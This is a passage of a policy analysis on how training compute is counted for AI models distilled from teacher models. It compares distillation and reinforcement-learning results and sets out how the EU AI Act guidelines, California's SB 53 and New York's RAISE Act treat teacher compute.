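The reinforcement-learning copy trained for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science, with 512 answers per step. DeepSeek does not give the answers' average length, but if it was 5,000 tokens, generating them and training on them took about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. The table leaves out the base model's pre-training, which is the same for both copies. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

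| | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |
| Added compute, student only | 7 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Added compute with generation | 7 × 10^21 | 2–5 × 10^21 |
| Added compute with teacher training | 7 × 10^21 | 3.5 × 10^24 |

The distilled copy scores higher on all four tests, by 26 percentage points on AIME, although the generation-only rule probably gives it the lower compute total. Pre-training the base model took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so both totals round to the same number.

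Smaller models seem to depend even more on a teacher. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a small mixture-of-experts model did not meaningfully improve AIME scores. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 55.5 per cent, though it started from a newer base model.

The apparent size of the teacher's contribution also depends on how good the reinforcement learning was. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares R1's 32-billion-parameter student with DAPO, a model that other researchers made from the same base with a different reinforcement-learning method. DAPO averaged 93.6 per cent and the student 91.4. Scores that high make good models hard to tell apart, and DAPO does less well on harder problems. Still, the result is a reason not to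 treat DeepSeek's 26 points as a fixed benefit of having a teacher.

### Large gains from 920 answers

A much smaller experiment shows an even wider gap between compute and capability. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had R1 answer each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once. They trained Qwen2.5-32B five times on the full set of answers, including the wrong ones, which made up about 15 per cent. They then compared the student with its base model and with DAPO, which had trained on 17,000 problems.

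| | Base model | DAPO | Student of R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8% | 50.6% | 61.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3% | 32.9% | 50.0% |
| HMMT February 2025 | 1.9% | 13.8% | 34.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9% | 48.7% | 60.0% |

HMMT is another school mathematics competition. Two other models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning also scored below the student on every test.

If R1's answers averaged 10,000 tokens, generating them took about 7 × 10^17 FLOP and training the student on them took about 9 × 10^18. This experiment achieved roughly four fifths of the improvement that DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter student made on AIME 2024, with less than 1 per cent of the added compute. The comparison is approximate because the two groups used different test settings. Even so, generation compute does not measure how much the student gained, since going from 920 examples to 800,000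 increased that compute several hundredfold and added about 11 points.

The base model may already have had much of the ability, and the examples may have taught it to use that ability reliably. Given eight attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the base model solved 46.9 per cent of them. But the student solved 82.7 per cent with eight attempts, so greater reliability can't explain all of the improvement.

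The student also writes far longer answers. On AIME 2024 it used about 14,000 tokens per problem, compared with 1,100 for the base model and 7,900 for DAPO. The student learned from R1's outputs to try several approaches and go back over its mistakes, which takes more compute each time somebody uses the model. Training compute doesn't include this extra compute, whether or not it counts the teacher.

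### A teacher that scores the student's own answers

On-policy distillation is the arrangement described earlier in which the teacher scores each token of the student's own answers. In the version that Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes, the penalty for each token is

log q(x) − log p(x),

where q(x) is the probability that the student gave the token it wrote and p(x) is the probability the teacher gives it. The penalty is high where the student confidently wrote something the teacher considers unlikely. Reinforcement learning usually gives one verdict on a whole answer, whereas the teacher here shows the student where it went wrong.

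*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained on text from a teacher and scored 55.0 per cent on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU-hours, while distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 GPU-hours. On GPQA Diamond, the starting model scored 55.6 per cent, compared with 61.3 per cent after reinforcement learning and 63.3 per cent after distillation.

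Alibaba also measured the share of the 30 AIME 2024 problems that each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left this share at 90.0 per cent, while distillation raised it to 93.3 per cent. The difference is only one problem, too few to show that only the teacher gave the student new abilities.

GPU-hours are a poor measure of the teacher's share of the work. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), Qwen3-8B's teacher was Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model with 22 billion active parameters. The teacher uses 4.4 × 10^10 FLOP to score a token, and the student uses 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP to write the token and train on it. The generation-only rule would therefore add 69 per cent to the student's compute for this stage.

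Extra teacher operations add much less to training time than to the operation count, because scoring a finished answer is faster than writing one. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) replaced one 4-billion-parameter teacher with three frozen models totalling 16 billion parameters. This quadrupled the teachers' operations, but each training step took only 20 per cent longer.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated Alibaba's experiment in a simpler form and published FLOP for both teacher and student. It started from a Qwen3-8B-Base model that had reached 60 per cent on AIME 2024 after training on 400,000 problems with answers from another model. The table shows two ways to raise that score to 70 per cent. The figure for more teacher-written text assumes that the trend up to 400,000 problems would continue to 2 million.

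| Method | Teacher FLOP | Student FLOP | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More teacher-written text | 3.4 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^21 | about 70% (extrapolated) |
| On-policy distillation | 8.4 × 10^19 | 8.2 × 10^19 | 70% |

On-policy distillation takes 30 times less compute if generating the text counts, and 9 times less if the text already exists and the compute used to generate it isn't counted. It matters more to a regulator that two students with the same score can have very different totals under the generation-only rule. Their training after the base model, including the shared starting point, comes to about 6 × 10^21 and 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

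The teacher's figures are for Qwen3-32B, but Thinking Machines Lab used Qwen3-8B because it worked slightly better as a teacher. Scoring therefore took about a quarter of the compute shown in the table. Qwen3-8B was distilled from a larger model, and neither count includes that model's compute.

The next table compares these results with those of Hu and colleagues. It covers only the stage that produced the listed improvement. For Alibaba's run, we assume chips that peak at 10^15 operations per second and reach 20 per cent of that. For the last column, we also assume that both of Alibaba's teachers trained on 36 trillion tokens.

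| Student | AIME 2024 | Student only | With generation | With teacher training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, 920 answers from R1 | 17% to 61% | 9 × 10^18 | 1 × 10^19 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's run | 55% to 74% | 8 × 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Thinking Machines Lab's run | 60% to 70% | 8 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^20 | 6.9 × 10^24 |

Including data generation at most roughly doubles the student's own compute for the stage, while including teacher training multiplies it by at least several thousand. Compute does not rise with the size of the improvement in any of the three columns. The student with the largest gain used the least compute by every count, partly because it started from the lowest score.

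On-policy distillation is now common. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained with it. Researchers are also reducing the compute it needs. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with a 4-billion-parameter teacher improved from 11.7 to 30.1 per cent on mathematics problems. When the student's answers were cut short during training, it reached 29.4 per cent. The teacher has fewer tokens to score when answers are shorter, so the counted compute falls while the student ends up almost as capable.

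### What 16 million exchanges with Claude amount to

The figure of 16 million exchanges mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes them to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, working through about 24,000 accounts. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open Olmo 3 models, breaks the number down by company and assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, for a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. His assumption is two to five times the tokens per exchange assumed earlier.

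Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, so the table uses a teacher with 200 billion active parameters as a middle case and a range of 20 billion to 2 trillion, the same range it uses for GPT-4o.

| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens | FLOP, middle case | FLOP, full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.6–1.5 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^19 to 1.5 × 10^22 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 1.4–3.4 × 10^22 | 1.4 × 10^21 to 3.4 × 10^23 |
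| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 0.5–1.3 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^21 to 1.3 × 10^24 |

MiniMax's figure could reach 13 per cent of the European threshold for systemic risk, but only with the largest teacher and the longest exchanges. In the middle case it is about 1 per cent. Counting these queries would rarely change whether a large model exceeds the threshold.

Lambert doubts that the queries explain much of the Chinese models' ability. He expects DeepSeek's queries to have a negligible effect, but thinks the other two companies' queries could meaningfully improve the later stages of training, since Olmo 3 used a comparable dataset of only 20 billion tokens. A developer still has to work out how to use the text, though, and researchers have often seen a teacher's answers make a student worse. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the student has to write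 its own answers.

The volume alone doesn't show that DeepSeek's queries were unimportant. At 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, they approach the 4.3 billion that DeepSeek used to train R1's students, and Hu and colleagues got a large improvement from about 9 million tokens. Lambert's conclusion is more convincing as a claim about the student, because those experiments started from base models that had learned little about long reasoning, whereas DeepSeek already had its own strong reasoning model. A few billion tokens from Claude would probably teach DeepSeek's model much less.

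In a later article, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*, Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly describes data from leading models as an excellent way to start a student reasoning, but far from the main cause of Chinese companies' progress. If they are right, the generation-only rule may become more accurate, because a student's reinforcement learning is part of its own training and counts in full. The spread of on-policy distillation tends to make the rule less accurate, because in that method a teacher replaces some of the reinforcement learning.

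Long production chains also make it hard to say how much a teacher contributed. *The distillation panic*, also by Lambert, describes a developer who uses a GPT model to create training data for a small model that converts PDFs to text. The small model then processes a huge number of documents, and a new model trains on the result. The generation-only rule counts the small model's forward passes toward the new model's total but omits the GPT model's, because they belong to the small model's training. Each extra link in the chain puts the strongest model further from the operations that are counted.

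### Where the gains stop

The results so far come mostly from mathematics competitions, which suit distillation well. R1's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 per cent on AIME 2024, against 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o. But it scored only 16.9 per cent on LiveCodeBench, against 32.9 for GPT-4o, and was 16 points behind on GPQA Diamond. A regulator who looked only at AIME would greatly overestimate the student's capability.

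Broader tests show much smaller gains. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) tested models on practical tasks such as extracting information, writing and planning. Training on R1's data improved the Qwen models by 1.63 per cent overall and the Llama models by 2.65 per cent. Several students got worse at understanding text, and some got worse at extracting information or writing. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, beat R1's student of the same size by 2.56 per cent.

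Factual knowledge transfers poorly as well. In *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), a test of programming facts, R1's 32-billion-parameter student scored below R1 on 19 of 22 measures, usually by 15 points or more. A few billion tokens of worked solutions can't contain everything a model with 671 billion total parameters has learned, and a student with a twentieth as many parameters has less room to store it.

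The student's own pre-training also matters. Two students distilled from R1, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on the same examples, but the larger one had no clear advantage. It scored slightly lower on AIME, at 70.0 against 72.6 per cent, and slightly higher on GPQA Diamond.

A teacher can even be too strong for its student. Busbridge and colleagues observed this "capacity gap" in controlled experiments. As the teacher improved, its predictions became harder for the student to match, and beyond a certain point a better teacher produced a worse student. They attribute this to a difference in how well the two models can learn, and a difference in size is only one cause of that. Lambert reports that, in practice, builders of open reasoning datasets have struggled to switch to the strongest available models as teachers, and that the best teacher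 is often a smaller, surprising choice. These findings are a problem for a rule that adds the teacher's training compute to the student's total, because the total keeps rising with a better-trained teacher after the student has stopped benefiting.

Distillation can also make a model less accurate when the teacher and student are the same size. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) had reasoning models teach themselves. The teaching copy was given extra information that the learning copy was not, such as the solution to a maths problem. Across five models, accuracy on competition problems fell by up to 17 per cent of its previous level, though all the operations involved would count toward the model's total.

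According to Epoch AI, models distilled from R1 appear to need several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models to reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude less to reach the same score on MATH. Epoch AI's evidence on broad abilities is thinner. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5's only about 56 per cent of the time, although GPT-5 mini does considerably worse on some benchmarks. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs by a factor of several, though probably not ten.

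That is the best available estimate of how far the generation-only rule understates a student's general ability, but it is an admitted guess. With a factor of four, a student with a total of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like an ordinary model at the European threshold for systemic risk. The student in Case A, at 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, would still be far below it. No single factor would be reliable for a narrow skill such as competition mathematics, because the gain depends heavily on the test and on what the base model could already do.

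### Experiments that are still missing

The generation-only rule's main omission is the teacher's training compute, and nobody appears to have tested how much this matters for a modern reasoning model. Busbridge and colleagues varied the teacher's training compute, but they measured only how well students predict web text. Niklaus and colleagues varied the teacher's size, which also changed its training compute. No published study of students that learn from worked answers seems to vary only how long the teacher trained while keeping its size and the number of generated tokens fixed.

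Such an experiment would not be very expensive. A developer could save copies of a 10-billion-parameter teacher after 1, 4 and 16 trillion tokens, give each copy the same reinforcement learning, and have it generate the same number of tokens to train identical students. Training the teacher would take just under 10^24 FLOP, and generating 4 billion tokens with each copy would take only about 8 × 10^19 FLOP. The three students would have the same total under the generation-only rule, so any difference in their scores would come from compute that the rule omits.

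It would also help to know how much ordinary training an undistilled model needs to match a distilled student on a wide range of tests. Epoch AI had to infer this from models that differ in many other ways. For thresholds meant to limit serious harm, the tests should include dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. The comparisons above cover mathematics, coding, science questions and everyday language tasks, and none measures how much of a teacher's skill at dangerous tasks a student picks up.

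## What the European Commission's guidance counts

The European Union has a rule for counting the compute of distilled models. It is based on recital 111 of the AI Act, under which a model's cumulative training compute covers activities meant to improve its capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Recitals explain a law but don't add obligations, and this one doesn't mention teacher models. The European Commission filled in the details in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines, which it does not appear to have revised since. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

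The annex has a general rule that providers should account for all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Examples of what to count and what to leave out follow. For the 10^25 threshold, the result is close to the generation-only rule:

| Compute | Generation-only rule | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | counts | counts |
| Writing private text, including rejected samples | counts | counts |
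| Writing text that is publicly accessible | counts | need not count |
| Computing a teacher's logits | counts | not mentioned, probably counts |
| Filtering human-written text with a model | does not count | not mentioned, probably counts |
| Training the teacher | does not count | need not count |
| Training behind weights the student inherits | counts | counts |

### Two totals for one student

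The guidelines define training compute in two ways. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, a provider counts the cumulative compute described above. For models without systemic risk, only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" counts, so none of the teacher's compute is included. A student therefore has one total for the 10^23 threshold and another for the 10^25 threshold.

The difference can change whether a small model counts as general-purpose. Suppose again that a teacher with 100 billion parameters supplied logits for all of a student's training data, and that the student is the Commission's example model with 3.8 billion parameters. Under the generation-only rule, the student's total is 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission would compare only the 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP of student training with that threshold, which puts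 the model below it. The threshold is an indicator, though, and a model below it still qualifies if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

The Commission wanted a test that the many affected companies could apply easily, and they can calculate a student model's training compute without records from its teacher. The Commission's worked examples follow the same approach. One describes an unnamed model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which matches Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, a model that learned partly from larger ones. The Commission puts its compute at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which covers only the student's training.

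### Private text, public text and rejected samples

A provider must count the forward passes that generated its synthetic data unless the data is publicly accessible. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to arrive at the 10. By the same logic, the developer in Case A counts the compute for all 40 billion tokens its teacher generated. The Joint Research Centre study would have left such text out.

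Failed experiments in generating data need not count if the developer discards the results, since they improve the model only through what people learn from them. But they can be hard to tell apart from rejected samples, which do count. Suppose the developer in Case A generates its 40 billion tokens in four equal batches, each with a different style of prompt, and trains only on the best batch. Generation compute is 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP if the other three batches are rejected samples, but 4 × 10^21 FLOP if they are failed experiments, even though the developer did the same work.

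The exception for public data is the clearest departure from the generation-only rule. The Commission makes it because synthetic data that is public may be indistinguishable from other public data. This reason is persuasive for ordinary web pages, since a developer such as DeepSeek can't calculate the compute behind the model-written answers it finds there. It is much weaker for a labelled corpus such as SYNTH, since PleIAs published the chip-hours it took to generate. The exception still covers SYNTH, apparently even for PleIAs itself, because it depends on whether the data is public, not on who made it.

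A company near the threshold could lower its total by publishing the data its teacher generated. In the earlier example of two companies with identical models, the one that ran the teacher itself had a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If it published the dataset, its total would drop to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the Commission would no longer presume that the model poses systemic risk. The Commission doesn't define "publicly accessible" or say when the data must become so, so it's unclear whether a dataset behind a registration form would qualify, or one released a month after training. Publishing would also give competitors the data, which probably makes this option unattractive to most companies.

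### Estimates that may be 30 per cent off

Providers may use any method to estimate compute if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. A provider that reports 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 10^25. The margin allows for honest uncertainty, such as when a provider is planning a training run, and providers have to document their assumptions.

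A company that runs its own teacher can easily estimate its compute to within 30 per cent, but this can be impossible for a company that buys text from someone else's model. No single figure is within 30 per cent of every value in a range whose highest value is more than about 1.9 times its lowest. The highest estimate of phi-4's total is 3.7 times the lowest, because the size of GPT-4o is so uncertain. This doesn't matter for phi-4, since the whole range is far below 10^25, but it could be a real problem for a larger model whose teacher's size is undisclosed.

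The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Companies often run models with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones because it is faster. A teacher that generates data this way may need fewer chip-hours, but the student's total stays the same.

### Logits, graders and shared passes

The Commission never mentions logits. A provider could argue that the rule on synthetic data doesn't cover them, because people wrote every token the student in Case B reads. I think the wording supports counting the compute used to produce them. The general rule covers all compute that contributed to the student's capabilities, and the Commission says it can't list every method. It also dealt with distillation specifically and exempted only the training of "parent" models, its term for teachers, where it would have been natural to exempt running them as well.

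The same reasoning covers on-policy distillation. The generation-only rule leaves out a model that only filters human-written text, but the Commission's general rule appears to include it because filtering makes the student better. Filters aren't among the Commission's exceptions, although companies may not expect them to count. The exceptions cover training a reward model but not running one.

Llama 4 Maverick is a harder case because its teacher, Behemoth, generated most of the logits used to train Maverick while Behemoth was itself being trained. The Commission exempts "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation". Read literally, this exemption covers the forward passes that produced those logits, which keeps Maverick below the 10^25 threshold. Under the general rule, those passes would count, and Maverick's total could exceed the threshold. Lawyers usually give a specific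 exception priority over a general rule, so Meta would have the stronger argument.

### Students that inherit weights

A developer can create a student by removing most of a large model's parameters, a technique called pruning, and training the rest on the large model's outputs. When a model incorporates existing weights, the guidelines require its developer to count the compute used to train them. The exemption for parent models doesn't apply here, because the earlier training is part of the student itself.

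The table applies these rules to the student with 10 billion parameters and the teacher with 200 billion.

| Student | Total for the 10^25 line | Presumed systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, text kept private | 3.2 × 10^23 | no |
| Case A, text published | 3.0 × 10^23 | no |
| Case B, logits counted | 2.3 × 10^24 | no |
| Case A, but pruned from the teacher | 2.4 × 10^25 | yes |

Student training alone takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so all four are also above the line for general-purpose models.

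The last row counts all of the teacher's training compute, even though the pruned student keeps only a twentieth of the teacher's parameters. This is more defensible than counting a twentieth of the compute, because the parameters it keeps were trained together with the others and wouldn't have had the same values without them. A developer could still argue for the smaller figure, since the Commission asks for the compute used to train the weights that went into the new model. That would give 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the teacher's training and a total of 1.5 × 10^24, well below the threshold.

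The exemption for parent models confusingly applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". This probably means that when a model is trained on its own outputs, the provider doesn't have to count its earlier training a second time. Read literally, the phrase would let the provider leave out that earlier training entirely. That can't be the intention, because the Commission separately requires providers to count any compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

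### When teacher and student are legally one model

Section 2.2 of the guidelines comes close to treating a student as part of its teacher, which would make it unnecessary to count the student's operations. The Commission understands "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the same provider later develops from that run belongs to the same model.

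The student in Case A is better seen as outside its teacher's lifecycle, because it has its own pre-training run on 5 trillion tokens. If it were part of that lifecycle, it would share the teacher's systemic-risk status, whatever its own compute total. A student that the same company prunes from the teacher and then trains briefly has no large pre-training run of its own, so the company would have to cover it in the teacher's risk assessment. A pruned student that gets trillions of tokens of further training falls between these two cases, and the Commission gives no figure for how large a run has to be to start a new lifecycle.

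A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with duties of its own, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

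The "original model" here is the one whose weights the company changes, so the teacher's size doesn't matter. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student of R1 shows how little distillation meets this test. DeepSeek started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, so the one-third threshold is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on R1's answers took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 600 times less than the threshold, yet it produced one of the largest improvements among the experiments described earlier. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present and describes the test as forward-looking. It could still find that a smaller modification had significantly changed a model, since the threshold is only an indicator.

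### What changed after the April 2025 draft

Three months before the guidelines, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, published a draft for comment, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. The draft counts activities that form part of training or feed directly into it, and gives synthetic data generation as an example. It has no exception for public data. It allows reasonable estimates where a company may not know how many samples the generator rejected because it used someone else's model or bought a finished dataset.

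Casper and colleagues took the Commission's draft approach to include the compute of teachers. Section 3.4 of the April draft doesn't support this if they meant the compute used to train the teacher. The section mentions neither distillation nor teachers. It requires providers to include the training of "original models" only when a model combines several others or reuses their parameters, and a student trained from scratch does neither. The draft counts the compute used to run the teacher to generate data but not the compute used to train it, and the final guidelines state this exclusion explicitly.

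Several other changes affect students:

| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Line for general-purpose models | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Public synthetic data | no exception | need not count |
| Reused parameters | training of the "original models" | training of the weights reused |
| Tolerance | approximations that change the result by under 5% | error of up to 30% |
| Estimate before the large training run | pre-training only | cumulative compute |
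| Line for modifying an ordinary model | about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | a third of the original's compute |

The new wording on reused parameters created the uncertainty about pruned students. Under the draft, the whole teacher would clearly have counted. The change to advance estimates, by contrast, requires a developer planning to use a teacher's logits to include the teacher's compute in its estimate before training begins. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to cross 10^25.

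The final test for modifications is far more lenient than the draft's. R1's 32-billion-parameter student was close to the draft's threshold, at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP for training and up to 5 × 10^21 with data generation included. The AI Office had also proposed a second test, which added the modification's compute to the original model's. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 2 × 10^24 to train it on a teacher's outputs. The sum is 1.1 × 10^25, so under the draft the company would have had the duties for systemic risk. Under the final test, the company ordinarily doesn't become a provider, because the modification used less than a third of the original model's compute. The original developer isn't responsible for the extra risk either, since its own model was below the systemic-risk threshold.

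Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a note from the law firm DLA Piper, tells readers that distilled versions must take the original model's FLOP into account. Under the final text, this is true only if the student inherits the original's weights, not if it is trained from scratch. In Case A, the mistake would raise the total about 75-fold, from 3.2 × 10^23 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and lead the company to notify the Commission that it has a systemic-risk model when it doesn't.

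### Capable students below the threshold

The 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption. Under Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results and number of users. A student model whose ability comes from a teacher's training could therefore face the full obligations even though the compute for that training isn't counted in its total.

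Few students would qualify on capability alone, however. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission expects this level to rise over time. Students usually fall short of their teachers outside a few skills, as R1's students did on factual questions. The student of an unreleased teacher might be an exception if the teacher is well ahead of every model on the market. A popular student could qualify more easily through its impact.

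Designation is also slower than a compute threshold. A provider that expects to cross 10^25 has to notify the Commission before training ends, and its duties begin when the model meets the threshold. After a designation based on capability or impact, those duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider. By then the student may have been available for months, and if its developer published the weights, nobody can withdraw the copies. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

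A student can also be above the threshold without being especially capable. The student in Case B would reach 10^25 FLOP if it trained on 22 trillion tokens, mostly because of the compute used to produce the teacher's logits. The provider could then use benchmark results to argue that the student is not among the most advanced models, but the provider has to meet its obligations while the Commission considers the argument. Safety measures aren't a valid reason for an exemption, because the Commission regards them as managing a risk that still exists.

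The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025, but there appear to be no reports of a designation or a qualified alert as of early December 2026. The scientific panel is still new, and its members first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, require them to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. *EU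 draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years.

Information requests matter for distilled models because a provider reports its compute figure and method to the Commission only when it believes it has crossed 10^25, or will. A company that leaves logits out of its count and arrives at 8 × 10^24 sends no notification, so the AI Office won't learn of the omission unless it asks. Providers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for the AI Office, but models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, and many distilled students fall under that exemption. Martino Lena (2026) makes a similar complaint about safety testing in *How the EU AI Office Can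 See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, where companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and needn't disclose that they made a decision.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the European market before August 2025 into line with the Act. Most of the models in the earlier examples, including Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3, R1's students and Llama 4 Maverick, came out before August 2025, so the first disputes over a student's total are more likely to concern newer models.

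## What American laws and bills count

No American law has an equivalent of the Commission's annex on counting compute. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk, and each law explains how to count them in a sentence or two. None mentions synthetic data or teacher models. In 2025 New York passed a clause that covered distilled models without counting any of the teacher's operations, but it replaced that clause with California's wording in March 2026.

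### How far California's definition reaches

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 operations. In the text on the legal database CounselStack, the count includes "the original training run" and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that a developer later makes to a "preceding foundation model".

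| Compute | Generation-only rule | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | counts | counts |
| Writing text before the student's training | counts | probably does not count |
| Computing a teacher's logits | counts | unclear |
| Writing and grading answers in reinforcement learning | counts | probably counts |
| Training the teacher | does not count | does not count |
| Training behind weights the student inherits | counts | counts |

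A teacher usually writes text before the student's training run begins, and California's SB 53 lists only that run and what follows it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, but that estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run. It cites the EU's AI Act as an exception because the Act names synthetic data generation. California's legislators finished SB 53 more than a year after the EU adopted that wording, and they added fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the usual count, but not synthetic data. A regulator could argue that the list is incomplete because the law says only that the count "shall include" those items, but a company that left out the compute used to generate the teacher's text would have the better argument.

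Logits are harder to classify. If the teacher scores each batch as the student trains on it, the teacher's forward passes look like part of the training run. They look more like data preparation if the developer ran them months earlier and stored the results.

The wording most clearly covers generation compute in reinforcement learning, which can't proceed until the student has generated answers and something has graded them. It probably also covers on-policy distillation, since that is a later modification of the student and can't work without the teacher's scores.

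The definition excludes the teacher's own training when the student is trained from scratch, because the "preceding foundation model" is one that the developer modifies, and training the student leaves the teacher unchanged. A student pruned from its teacher is different because it keeps some of the weights from the teacher's original training run.

SB 53 puts its duties on a "frontier developer", a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. Even if the computing power used to generate training text counted toward that threshold, a company that bought its text could argue that the seller had used that computing power.

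### How New York's distillation clause worked

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, covered two kinds of frontier model when the legislature passed it in June 2025. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second was a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. An earlier version had no minimum cost for the student, so it could have covered one made for a few hundred dollars.

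The student's status depended on the teacher's. A developer had to know whether the teacher was above the threshold and what the student's training cost, but it didn't have to calculate how many of the teacher's operations to count toward the student. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes a similar approach to account for the teacher's compute.

The act's $5 million minimum didn't include generation compute, at least when generation was a separate job, because the act defined compute cost as the cost of "compute used in the final training run", at average American cloud prices. With the proportions of Case B, a developer could have spent $4 million on training a student and $27 million on scoring its data with a frontier teacher, and stayed below the minimum.

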